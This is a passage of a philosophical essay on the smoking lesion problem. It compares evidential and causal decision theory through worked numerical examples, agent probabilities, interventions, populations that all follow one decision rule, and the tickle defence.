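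The essay argues that abstaining from cigarettes, like a wet lawn, can have more than one cause. If you abstain because you can't stand tobacco, that is evidence that you don't have the lesion. If you would enjoy smoking and abstain purely to avoid cancer, the essay holds that you have learned nothing about your chances. An EDT agent should then compare smokers with abstainers among people who went through this reasoning before choosing. If the two groups get cancer equally often, EDT recommends smoking.

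A commenter objected that "smoke" and "not smoke" are the only acts available, and that abstaining for a particular reason is not a third act. The author replied that identifying an agent's options is a hard problem for every decision theory, and that an EDT agent could still ask whether "I decided not to smoke, for the purpose of avoiding cancer" would be good news. A simpler answer is that Susan can keep the two original acts and treat her reasoning as background information, because her credences should already reflect everything she knows, including that she has reasoned this way.

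A stronger objection, from a different comment, is that the more you want to smoke, the less likely you are to follow an argument that ends in giving up. If the lesion has this effect, then even among people who have all considered the same argument, those who go on to smoke will have the lesion more often. The essay treats it as part of the problem that people who quit despite enjoying cigarettes do as badly as lifelong smokers. Egan doesn't stipulate this, but it would follow if the lesion led people to smoke only by making them enjoy it. The tickle defence depends on an assumption of that kind.

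### Price's agent probabilities

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Susan has a more general reason to ignore the survey. On his view, she makes a mistake about probability if she treats her own choice as evidence about a smoking gene, and EDT is not to blame for the resulting bad advice.

To find the right probabilities, Price considers what would happen if a random device assigned people to smoke or to abstain. Nobody would expect those assigned to abstain to carry the gene less often. Price argues that a free agent should use the same probabilities when she makes the choice herself. Susan's chance of cancer is then 50 per cent whether or not she smokes, so EDT gives the same values as CDT and recommends smoking.

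Peter Menzies and Price introduced the term "agent probabilities" in 1993 for what Price describes as "probabilities as assessed from an agent's perspective". These can differ from an observer's. A doctor who sees Susan light a cigarette should become more confident that she has the lesion. On Price's view, Susan should not reason like the doctor while she is still deciding whether to smoke.

Price treats the agent differently because she has authority over what she does. He quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". In Price's view, Susan can overrule any prediction about her choice while she is deliberating, so no prediction can count as knowledge for her. The slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects it. Price extends the argument to the causes of an act. If Susan knew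 of an earlier condition that was supposed to determine her choice, she could do the opposite and break the connection. Price concludes that a deliberating agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle find out beforehand.

This argument is persuasive against a perfect correlation, but the lesion only makes smoking more likely. If a scan showed Susan that she had the lesion, she would know that 80 per cent of people with it smoke. She could still abstain without contradicting that figure, since the other 20 per cent abstain too. Even if every carrier can abstain, it doesn't follow that enough of them do to remove the correlation.

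Price also considers a correlation that the argument would not remove, between an act and something the agent could not discover before choosing. He says that such a correlation would count as causal. In his theory, saying that something depends causally on an act means that the act is evidence of it from the agent's own point of view, so EDT and CDT cannot really conflict. An earlier paper, *Agency and probabilistic causality*, used agency to help theories that define causation by probability, which otherwise have trouble telling causes from mere correlates.

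If an undetectable lesion were still correlated with people's deliberate choices, Price's theory would imply that smoking causes the lesion. Price considers this absurd in the familiar smoking case, and avoids it by denying that the correlation persists there when people deliberate. So Susan still needs a reason to think that the correlation doesn't persist.

### Is a decision an intervention?

Price's probabilities match CDT's because assigning people to smoke at random is an intervention. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), had already used causal diagrams to relate the two theories in a similar way. They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about.

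For Susan, this means adding her decision to the diagram as a separate cause of smoking, with no link to the lesion. Given the decision, her credence in the lesion stays at 50 per cent, so the ordinary EDT formula recommends smoking. If smoking has only its usual causes, the same formula recommends abstaining. Glymour and Meek, quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, concluded that the disagreement between the theories "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". Both sides can maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities, but they disagree about whether someone who makes a decision is intervening.

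*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* explains what an intervention requires with an experiment in which researchers pay people to take something. People might otherwise take it because they care about their health. Since the payment has nothing to do with how much they care, a paid participant's taking it is no evidence that they are health-conscious.

Susan's decision is less clearly an intervention than the payment is. The lesion tends to cause smoking, possibly by influencing what people decide. If it does, her decision is not an intervention in the required sense, and on Glymour and Meek's proposal she should use the figures that favour abstaining. Most causalists would still tell her to smoke, because smoking has no effect on the lesion even if the lesion affects her decision. They can use do(smoke) to work out what smoking would bring about without believing that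 her actual decision is uncaused. Glymour and Meek's proposal therefore does not fully reconcile the two theories.

Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends their analysis, including the lesson that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. Pearl and others go further and argue that sound decisions need a causal notation that ordinary probability theory lacks. A commenter on the sprinkler essay gave the example of Olympic sprinters, saying that fast runners are more likely to be wearing gold medals, but putting one on won't make you faster, and EDT has no notation for this difference. Someone answered that deciding to put on a medal is an event like any other, so EDT can condition on it. The first commenter replied that anyone who wrote down sensible rules for such decisions would end up with the rules for Pearl's do() operator.

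That may be right, but it doesn't show that EDT can't use the information. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. It is harder to explain how the agent learns which conditional probabilities to use. The blood pressure example shows that survey frequencies aren't enough. An evidentialist can learn the answer from experiments or from background knowledge about causes, since EDT doesn't restrict what counts as evidence. Needing such evidence is a bigger problem for those who hoped to keep causation out of decision-making altogether than for those who only want to rank acts by their news value.

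### Vassend's argument from doing nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that there are ordinary choices which EDT cannot represent even with such help. Your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, Vassend says, for two reasons:

1. Leaving it alone will not change the probability that it works.
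2. Trying to repair it will make it less likely to work.

Suppose that the computer freezes in one week out of three, so the chance of a good week is 2/3. Suppose also that a repair attempt would lower this chance to 1/2. Let t be your credence that you will attempt a repair. Your overall credence in a good week is then an average:

P(good week) = (1 − t) × 2/3 + t × 1/2

If t is 0.1, the result is 0.65. Leaving the computer alone therefore raises the probability of a good week from 0.65 to about 0.67, contrary to the first claim. An average of two different numbers is always below the higher one if the lower one has any weight. Vassend proves this for any number of acts, and concludes that a proponent of EDT can't accept both claims.

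The proof works even if people have no credences about their own acts, as long as their other credences are consistent with some assignment of probabilities to those acts. For example, someone who thinks they have a 20 per cent chance of passing a test whether or not they study can't reasonably be 90 per cent confident of passing.

In CDT, the two claims do not conflict. You keep the original probabilities if you leave a system alone, and replace them if you interfere. Vassend's more abstract example is a system that works when two of its parts are in the same state. Suppose each part has two states and is in each half the time, and one part adjusts to the other so that they match 90 per cent of the time. If you force the adjusting part into one state, you break this link, and the chance of a match falls to 50 per cent. But if you only observe the part in that state, the chance of a match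 is still 90 per cent.

The proof has a gap, because the contradiction arises only if interfering has a probability above zero. If t is 0, the average is exactly 2/3 and both claims are true. Vassend requires that at least one assignment of probabilities to the acts should fit, and this one does. So an evidentialist can accept both claims, but only if the rest of their credences imply that they are certain to leave the computer alone, which is little help to someone who is still deciding.

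A better reply is to give up the first claim. Vassend acknowledges that an evidentialist can say instead that leaving the computer alone makes a good week more likely than it was before. EDT then still ranks leaving it alone first, which is the right decision. He thinks this reply gives up too much, because your credence in a good week can no longer match the computer's record of 2/3 and comes to depend on what you expect yourself to do.

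The drawback seems small. The computer's record comes from weeks when nobody tried to repair it, so it should set your credence in a good week, given that you leave the computer alone, at 2/3. There is no reason for it to set your credence in a good week when you might be about to try a repair. As with the vaccine, the apparent problem comes from applying a frequency to the wrong reference class. Vassend is right that there is no simple way to express in EDT that doing nothing makes no difference, but this doesn't make EDT recommend the wrong act.

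Vassend also replies that an evidentialist could copy CDT's probabilities for the computer by adding the choice to the causal diagram, but he doubts that an evidentialist has any motive to do so. He argues that if evidentialists may arrive at their conditional probabilities however they like, the difference between EDT and CDT nearly disappears. Susan could then stipulate that her probability of cancer given smoking is whatever value CDT uses.

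But credences are beliefs, and Susan can't choose hers to suit a theory. If she thinks that people who deliberate as she does are much more likely to smoke when they have the lesion, her credence that she will get cancer is higher given that she smokes, and she should abstain according to EDT. According to CDT, she should smoke whether or not she believes this.

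## How a rule that acts on the correlation removes it

If other people share Susan's beliefs and tastes and reason as she does, they should all reach the same conclusion. Under EDT, each of them should abstain, because most smokers have the lesion. But if they all abstain, smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion within their group. How serious a problem this is for EDT depends on who else is in the population and how reliably people follow their decision rule.

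### A country where nobody smokes

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people, everyone follows EDT, trusts the original survey and so abstains from smoking. Half of them have the lesion, which is as likely to cause cancer as before.

| | Smokers | Abstainers | Abstainers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 0 | 500 | 450 |
| Without the lesion | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

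After the smokers quit, 500 of the 1,000 people still get cancer, the same number as before. The cancer rate among non-smokers has risen from 26 to 50 per cent because the former smokers have joined that group. Average utility has fallen from −45 to −50 because 500 people have given up a pleasure worth 10.

Two things can be correlated only if both vary, and smoking does not vary in this country because nobody smokes. The covariance of smoking and the lesion is P(smoke and lesion) − P(smoke) × P(lesion), which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. In the original population it was 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. In this country it is 0 − 0 × 0.5 = 0.

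P(lesion | smoke), the conditional probability used in EDT, is the share of smokers who have the lesion. When nobody smokes, this share is 0/0, which is undefined. The EDT value of smoking is then undefined too, so the formula no longer ranks smoking below abstaining.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how a follower of EDT could estimate the value of each act. She could watch similar agents facing the same decision, record what they observed, what they did and what utility they received, and base her estimates on those records. In this country, the records would contain 1,000 abstainers and no smokers.

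CDT doesn't have this gap, because its values of −40 and −50 depend on what smoking would cause and stay the same even if nobody has ever smoked. The citizens could take a figure for smokers from the old survey, but that survey describes people whose smoking varied with the lesion, and the citizens' smoking doesn't vary with it.

### When only some people follow the rule

Real populations include people who have never heard of EDT. Suppose that 90 per cent of people always abstain, on principle, and that the other 10 per cent behave like the original population. The lesion is equally common in both groups. In a population of 10,000, the numbers are:

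| | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 400 | 4,600 |
| Without the lesion | 100 | 4,900 |
| Everyone | 500 | 9,500 |

The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two variables, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. A yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In the original population, the coefficient was 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60. In the mixed population, the covariance is 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015, and the standard deviations are about 0.218 for smoking and 0.5 for the lesion, so the coefficient is 0.015 / (0.218 × 0.5), or about 0.14.

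Of the 500 smokers, 400 have the lesion, which is still 80 per cent, so learning that a person smokes is as informative as before. The coefficient has fallen because it measures how well smoking predicts the lesion across the whole population, and nearly everyone now abstains. About half the abstainers have the lesion, so learning that a person abstains gives you almost no information about whether they have it.

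The same thing happens as the share of principled abstainers grows:

| Always abstain | Correlation coefficient | Smokers with the lesion | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 80% | 74% | 26% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 80% | 74% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 80% | 74% | 49.9% |
| 100% | undefined | no smokers | no smokers | 50% |

EDT's advice depends on the last two columns. The gap in cancer risk falls from 48 points to about 25, then levels off at 24 for as long as anyone smokes, still well above the 10 points at which EDT starts to recommend abstaining. When 90 per cent abstain on principle, the value of smoking is −64 and the value of abstaining is −48.7. So a weak correlation across the population does not by itself undermine EDT's advice.

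The advice depends on Susan applying these figures to herself, but all 500 smokers come from the group that doesn't follow the rule. If she is certain that she is one of the 9,000 who do, the 80 per cent figure describes other people. If she is unsure which group she belongs to, smoking would indirectly be bad news, because it would show that she isn't a principled abstainer, and smokers who don't follow the rule usually have the lesion.

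### Slips that carry no news and slips that do

People sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do, and a small chance of this is called a tremble. If trembles lead even a few people to smoke, P(lesion | smoke) has a value again, but that value depends on why those people departed from their decision rule.

Suppose first that the trembles are independent of the lesion. Everyone's rule prescribes abstaining, but 2 per cent of carriers and 2 per cent of non-carriers smoke anyway. In a population of 10,000, that makes 100 smokers with the lesion and 100 without it. The cancer rate is 50 per cent among both smokers and abstainers, so EDT assigns −40 to smoking and −50 to abstaining.

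EDT now recommends smoking, because the correlation that was the reason to abstain disappears when everyone's rule prescribes abstaining. If everyone's rule instead prescribes smoking, and 2 per cent abstain by accident, the two cancer rates are again equal and smoking is again ahead by 10. Smoking is therefore the stable choice, meaning that it still comes out best when everyone's rule prescribes it.

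Independent trembles work like a small experiment. The philosopher Schwarz explains that interventions are possible because of error terms, which are causes of an act that are independent of its other causes in the model. One example is the payment to participants in an experiment. The accidental trembles play the same role here, and they give EDT the same figures that CDT gets from do(smoke).

Now suppose that the lesion drives the trembles. Everyone's rule still prescribes abstaining, but 4 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of other people smoke against it:

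| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 200 | 180 | 4,800 | 4,320 |
| Without the lesion | 50 | 5 | 4,950 | 495 |
| Everyone | 250 | 185 | 9,750 | 4,815 |

The cancer rate is 185/250 = 74 per cent among smokers and 4,815/9,750 = 49.4 per cent among abstainers, a gap of nearly 25 percentage points. The EDT values are −64 for smoking and −49.4 for abstaining, so abstaining is stable.

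A rule that prescribes smoking is not stable if the lesion also makes people less likely to abstain by mistake. Suppose that everyone's rule prescribes smoking, but 1 per cent of carriers and 4 per cent of other people abstain anyway. Only 20 per cent of the abstainers have the lesion, so their cancer rate is 26 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent among smokers. EDT then assigns a value of −40.6 to smoking and −26 to abstaining, so everyone's rule switches back to abstaining.

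The trembles can be as rare as you like. If almost everyone abstains, the abstainers' cancer rate is about 50 per cent, and EDT recommends abstaining when the smokers' rate is above 60 per cent. The smokers' rate exceeds that threshold when more than 62.5 per cent of them have the lesion, which only requires carriers to tremble more than 5/3 times as often as non-carriers. EDT would therefore advise everyone to abstain whether the tremble rates were 4 per cent for carriers and 1 per cent for non-carriers, or four in a million and one in a million.

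This sensitivity is a reason to be wary of using trembles to repair EDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein note that conditional probabilities are undefined for acts an agent is certain not to perform. They consider making the agent uncertain about what it will do, but find this unsatisfactory. In their example, an agent is almost sure to take a worse action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Evidential reasoning may then rank the worse action first. Smoking in the country of lesion-driven slips is similar, since it happens only when something has gone wrong.

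An evidentialist could answer that Susan should use whatever evidence there is about smokers. But the 250 smokers all smoked against their own rule, and Susan wants to know what to expect if she smokes because she has decided to, which nobody in this population has done. Whether accidental smokers are a good guide to deliberate ones is another version of the reference-class problem.

### Sjölander's model

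Sjölander builds the decision rule into the causal model, which makes it possible to say exactly when the lesion can affect what people do. The model has six variables, each with its own equation:

- Lesion: G := f(e₁)
- Decision theory: D := f(e₂)
- Subjective model, or what the agent believes about the population: M := f(D, e₃)
- Smoking: A := f(D, M, G, e₄)
- Cancer: Y := f(G, A, e₅)
- Utility: U := f(A, Y, e₆)

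Each f is a different function of unspecified form. The symbol := means that the quantities on the right cause the one on the left. The e terms are error terms, which stand for everything else that affects each variable and are assumed to be independent of one another. An agent is one complete set of values for the error terms. Cancer depends partly on smoking because Sjölander allows that smoking may harm some people, though in Susan's case that effect is zero.

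Sjölander remarks that the lesion can affect smoking only if some people in the population follow neither EDT nor CDT. Anyone who follows either theory does what it prescribes given their beliefs, so the lesion has no influence on whether they smoke. A population made up entirely of such people could not produce the original survey results.

The remark depends on Sjölander's stated assumption that the lesion does not appear in the equations for the decision theory or the subjective model. If a modeller puts it in either equation, the lesion can affect smoking even if everyone follows EDT or CDT. A lesion that worked by changing people's desires would also have to enter through one of these equations.

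Sjölander proves three theorems about imposing one decision theory on everyone, using two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their own theory asks them to calculate. The second is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads to. Following CDT must not make people miserable by making them introspective, for example. The results are:

1. Under the first assumption, EDT prescribes the same act to everyone, and so does CDT. Both rely on population averages, and everyone who has the averages right gets the same answer.
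2. Under both assumptions, imposing CDT gives an average utility at least as high as imposing any other theory that prescribes one act to everyone. The earlier result that CDT never does worse than EDT follows from this.
3. Under both assumptions, imposing what Sjölander calls personal decision theory does at least as well as imposing any theory at all.

In personal decision theory, each agent maximises her own expected utility under an intervention, rather than the population's average. Suppose 60 per cent of people would be happy only if they smoked and 40 per cent only if they abstained, with happiness worth 1 and unhappiness worth 0. Everyone would smoke under CDT, for an average utility of 0.6, whereas under personal decision theory each person would do what makes them happy, for an average of 1. In Susan's case, smoking adds 10 to everyone's utility, so everyone would smoke under either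 theory.

The third theorem is less impressive than it sounds. A follower of personal decision theory with correct beliefs knows exactly how she herself would fare under each act, so it is not surprising that no rule beats hers. Susan lacks this knowledge, since she doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

The first assumption also raises a problem for EDT, and Sjölander admits that it has a "touch of circularity". EDT chooses the act with the highest average utility among the people who perform it, but those averages don't exist until people have acted. Sjölander answers that the agent's beliefs come first and cause her act. Once everyone has acted, the facts may match the beliefs.

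This answer works when the population includes other people whose smoking supplies the averages. It does not work in the country where everyone follows EDT, because nobody smokes and so there are no facts about smokers to make the citizens' beliefs right or wrong. In the theorems, people under an imposed EDT have correct beliefs about the population before the policy, which is why they all abstain. If a few independent trembles had produced some smokers and people updated on a new survey, they would smoke under EDT and do as well as followers of CDT.

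### Who is better off?

The taunt "if you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" is a standard argument for EDT. In Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues note, followers of EDT almost always leave as millionaires and followers of CDT almost never do. In the original survey, abstainers are also better off than smokers. But the averages look different if everyone has to do the same thing:

| | Average in the survey | Average if everyone did it |
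|---|---|---|
| Smoking | −64 | −40 |
| Abstaining | −26 | −50 |

In the survey, abstainers come out 38 ahead of smokers because they gain 48 from having the lesion less often and lose 10 by not smoking. If everyone makes the same choice, half of them have the lesion whether they all smoke or all abstain, so abstaining no longer brings the gain of 48, but they would still lose 10 by not smoking.

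The taunt is also about which rule people follow, while the survey groups them by whether they smoked. In the mixed population, the nine people in ten who abstain on evidentialist principle average −50. The rest average −45, because they get cancer just as often and half of them enjoy smoking. If that tenth followed CDT instead, they would all smoke and average −40, so the evidentialists would still be worse off.

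This answers the taunt only if the lesion is equally common among followers of each rule. Otherwise, a difference in average utility between the two groups might again reflect who has the lesion. Imposing a rule on everyone avoids this problem because it doesn't change who has the lesion, though an evidentialist can still reject that test.

### A lesion that influences the rule

Neal describes a world in which the lesion is more common among followers of one rule. Everyone wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. They all know about the correlation, and also know from a randomised trial that smoking is harmless. In interviews, smokers and abstainers show no difference in what they believe or want. The only explanation left is that the lesion makes people more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke.

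A population in which everyone always follows either EDT or CDT can keep the full correlation of 0.60, as long as the lesion helps to determine which theory people follow. Suppose that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of other people follow CDT, and everyone else follows EDT. The followers of CDT smoke and the followers of EDT abstain, which reproduces the original survey table. Followers of CDT average −64 and followers of EDT average −26.

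Ahmed considers a lesion of this kind absurd, because a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion could not be making them smoke by influencing which theory they follow. Neal agrees about the version Ahmed has in mind, but replies that one can equally well imagine a world where everybody knows about the correlation.

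Ellery Eells objected on different grounds, arguing that a common cause could not affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that people can try hard to be rational and still get decision theory wrong. The long debate over Newcomb's problem shows that many of them do, whichever side is right. This seems a fair reply, because Eells's objection requires everyone in the population to have settled a question philosophers still dispute.

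Neal thinks that EDT would tell people in this world to abstain, but that they should smoke anyway. He asks us to imagine noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who don't. Few of us would try to avoid cancer by doing things we considered irrational. He concedes that one of the smoker's usual replies, that the healthy abstainers "could have done better", is weaker here, because without the lesion they would have found it hard to see why they should smoke.

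Whether EDT recommends abstaining in Neal's world depends on what people know about themselves. Someone who knows that she follows EDT already puts her chance of having the lesion at 20 per cent, and she learns nothing more by abstaining. Followers of EDT never smoke, so for her the probability of having the lesion given that she smokes is undefined. Her choice gives her evidence about the lesion only if she doesn't yet know which rule she will use. That is possible, since people can follow a rule without being able to name it, but it is an odd position for someone consciously applying EDT.

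### Is the problem ill-posed?

Some writers conclude that the smoking lesion problem contradicts itself. Demski's online essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) calls it ill-posed because the story says that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but if those people follow EDT, they are not inclined to smoke at all. Demski therefore argues that the problem does not support CDT, while granting that the "why aren't you rich?" argument does not work against smoking here. The essay then proposes a repaired version with robots that do not know their own preferences.

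The discussion *hypothetical paradoxes* considers a stronger lesion, a gene that makes all its carriers smoke. One commenter observed that if EDT users never smoke, teaching everyone EDT would eliminate the gene from a population. Teaching cannot change anyone's genes, so the carriers must be unable to learn EDT or to act on it. The commenter concluded that no one in such a story can faithfully follow a rule that prescribes a different act.

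Another participant objected even to a lesion that merely influences people, arguing that the confusion comes from treating a choice as free while stipulating that something else helps determine it, and that EDT is not to blame. This objection goes too far, because people still decide whether to order dessert even though hunger influences their choice.

Demski's objection is stronger, but it applies to a particular population. The contradiction arises if everyone always follows EDT and the lesion affects neither their rule nor its inputs. Egan doesn't include these conditions in describing the case. He says that the lesion tends to cause smoking, which is true in the mixed population even though 90 per cent of people there abstain on principle.

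One version of the objection concerns only Susan. If she is certain that she follows EDT and certain that it prescribes abstaining, her credence that she will smoke is zero, so she has no conditional probabilities given smoking. But someone who is certain of taking an umbrella likewise has no credence in rain given leaving it at home. If this is a defect, it comes from combining EDT with complete self-knowledge, and it would arise in any decision.

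One way to avoid the contradiction is to suppose that the lesion sometimes overrides the rule. A carrier decides to abstain, but the lesion occasionally makes her smoke anyway, and she cannot tell that it did. This is the population with lesion-driven trembles. Abstaining is good news there because it shows that the lesion has not overridden her decision.

This reply makes EDT's advice hard to use. Deciding to abstain does not prevent a takeover, since 4 per cent of carriers smoke despite deciding not to. If Susan could tell that she was in control, smoking on purpose would not be a sign of a takeover, and the argument for abstaining would fail. The reply therefore works only if she cannot tell a decision from a lapse, even while she is carefully working out what to do.

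The other way is to compare whole decision rules. Although "a perfect follower of EDT who smokes" is a contradiction, a person can consistently have a rule that prescribes smoking. Susan can therefore compare how people with that rule fare with how people whose rule prescribes abstaining fare. If the lesion doesn't influence people's rules, half of each group has it, and smoking does better, with an average of −40 against −50 for abstaining. In Neal's world, abstaining does better, with an average of −26 against −64 for smoking.

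So an evidentialist who compares rules no longer has to suppose anything impossible, but still needs to know whether the lesion affects which rule people follow. The method can even count against EDT. If the lesion made people follow EDT, so that 80 per cent of EDT followers and only 20 per cent of CDT followers had it, the EDT followers would abstain and average −74, while the CDT followers would smoke and average −16. A participant in *hypothetical paradoxes* complained that a gene like this could be used against any decision theory. Imposing the rules instead gives −40 for CDT and −50 for EDT in all of these worlds, provided that EDT prescribes abstaining and the policy doesn't affect who has the lesion.

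## The tickle defence: what an agent learns from its own desires

If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, Susan can learn something about it before she chooses by noticing whether she wants a cigarette. The tickle defence of EDT builds on this, and is named after the "tickle" the lesion is supposed to produce, a noticeable sign such as a craving. Once Susan has noticed the craving, smoking would tell her nothing more about the lesion, so EDT has no reason to advise against it. Nozick had encountered the same point when he admitted that Joe's liking for academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it.

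### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by changing what they desire and believe.
2. Anything else that affects whether people smoke is unrelated to the lesion.
3. So, among people with the same desires and beliefs, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion.
4. Susan knows what she desires and believes before she chooses.
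5. So her credence that she has the lesion is the same given that she smokes as given that she abstains.
6. Smoking does not cause cancer, so her credence in cancer is also the same given either act.
7. She would rather smoke, so EDT recommends smoking.

Suppose that 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of other people feel a strong desire to smoke. Of the people who feel it, 87.5 per cent smoke, and of those who don't, 12.5 per cent smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. The share of carriers who smoke is then 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8, and the share of other people is 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2, as in the original survey. In a population of 8,000, half of whom have the lesion, the numbers are:

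| | Smokers | Smokers who get cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the desire | 3,500 | 2,870 | 500 | 410 |
| Don't feel it | 500 | 90 | 3,500 | 630 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 2,960 | 4,000 | 1,040 |

The bottom row gives the usual cancer rates of 74 per cent for smokers and 26 per cent for abstainers. But among people who feel the desire, the rate is 82 per cent for both smokers and abstainers, and among people who don't, it is 18 per cent for both. The EDT values are therefore:

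- With the desire: 10 − 82 = −72 for smoking and −82 for abstaining
- Without the desire: 10 − 18 = −8 for smoking and −18 for abstaining

Smoking is ahead by 10 in both cases, the same margin that CDT gives. Noticing the desire is bad news, since it raises Susan's credence in cancer from 50 to 82 per cent. But she gets this news before she chooses, and abstaining would not lower her credence.

The defence works because, once Susan has felt the tickle, neither smoking nor abstaining would change how sure she is that she has the lesion. She doesn't need to find out whether she has it. Neal describes the tickle as removing her uncertainty, but with these numbers she is still only 90 per cent sure that she has the lesion.

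The calculation treats the desire as an urge, separate from the 10 units of utility that everyone gets from smoking. If the lesion instead works by making people prefer smoking, Susan has evidence from the start that she has the lesion, because Egan stipulates that she prefers smoking and knows it. Her credences would then never have been the survey's figures of 74 and 26 per cent.

### Eells and the metatickle

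Ellery Eells developed the defence in a 1981 article and then in a book, *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). In the book, Eells argued that EDT prescribes the same actions as CDT in all the supposed counterexamples, so decision theory can do without special causal machinery.

Eells's central assumption, quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), is that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act the best one for her. Eells also assumed that the agent believes this. The sign she needs is then a fact about her own credences and utilities, which Eells called a metatickle, and it need not be a craving. For example, a lesion might make people care less about their health in old age without making them crave anything. Someone who knew her own utilities would still notice this.

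If R states Susan's credences and utilities, Eells's conclusion is:

P(lesion | smoke and R) = P(lesion | abstain and R)

The book's argument also assumed that the lesion itself screens off smoking from cancer. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended EDT without this assumption.

Paul Horwich objected that Susan may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she may doubt that she chooses by maximising expected utility. She could then learn something about the process from her choice, and so about whether she has the lesion.

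Eells replied in 1984 by extending the agent's self-knowledge to her deliberation. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a version in which the agent calculates the value of each act, notices which way she is leaning, and recalculates with this new information, continuing until nothing changes. Eells held that by the end, her acts would no longer be evidence about anything she believes they cannot affect.

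Ahmed similarly suggests that someone who can't introspect her desire would discover it by deciding to smoke. Schwarz disputes this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. If Susan is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. On the survey figures, smoking is worth −64 and abstaining −26, whether she is 50 or 95 per cent confident. Once she is certain that she will smoke, the EDT value of abstaining is undefined, so she can no longer compare the two options.

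The objection assumes that her conditional probabilities stay at 74 and 26 per cent while she thinks. On Eells's account they should move closer together, because she is learning about her attitudes as well as her likely act. But this happens only if deliberation reveals her attitudes, and she could become more confident that she will smoke without learning what they are.

### How well must Susan know herself?

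Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis says that such a person might still face the problem if something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choice, or if she cannot tell how strong they are until she acts.

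Jackson and Pargetter published another critique, *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983). A 1985 collection reprinted it with a postscript by Jackson on the metatickle version and a reply by Eells.

Even slight doubt about her own desire can change what EDT recommends to Susan. Suppose that she is 90 per cent sure she feels the desire, and thinks it affects her choice as it affects other people's. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that she has the desire becomes:

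- Given that she smokes: (0.9 × 0.875) / (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125) = 98.4 per cent
- Given that she abstains: (0.9 × 0.125) / (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875) = 56.25 per cent

Her credence in cancer is then 81 per cent if she smokes and 54 per cent if she abstains. Smoking is worth −71 and abstaining −54, so EDT recommends abstaining. Abstaining is good news because it suggests that she was wrong about having the desire. EDT recommends smoking only if she is more than about 97 per cent sure either that she has the desire or that she doesn't.

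That standard is hard to meet for a feeling that comes in degrees. A smoker may be sure that she wants a cigarette but unsure whether she wants it as strongly as carriers usually do. If the strength of the desire indicates the lesion, her choice could still be evidence of whether she has the lesion.

Ahmed, following Horwich, suggests that an agent can't apply a decision rule without full information about her own credences and utilities. Schwarz calls this confused. Decision theory requires an agent to choose an act that maximises expected utility given the beliefs and desires she actually has, and she can do this without knowing what they are. Someone might reliably order the dish she will enjoy most while being quite wrong about how much she likes each one. Susan may be unable to do the calculation on paper without knowing her utilities, but the theory doesn't require her to.

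Huttegger defends the self-knowledge assumption with a remark by Robert Stalnaker, who doubted that people could act on their beliefs without some introspective access to them. Stalnaker allowed that this access might be unconscious. If beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs. Allowing for unconscious access makes the assumption easier to accept, but it doesn't show that everyone's access is accurate enough to meet a standard like Susan's 97 per cent.

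Huttegger also replies to Lewis that CDT makes heavy demands too, since an agent has to identify and weigh every relevant causal relation. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory, not how well ordinary people could follow them. But the two theories make very different demands of Susan. She already knows the causal relations, and CDT recommends smoking however little she knows about her desires.

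### Unknown desires and Smoking Lesion 2

Ahmed has another argument that is supposed to need less self-knowledge. Suppose that under EDT, Susan should abstain, and that she knows smoking is worse news than abstaining and knows that this will be her reason if she abstains. By abstaining, she would learn only that she responds to such reasons. That might show that she follows EDT, but not whether she has the lesion. So smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the assumption.

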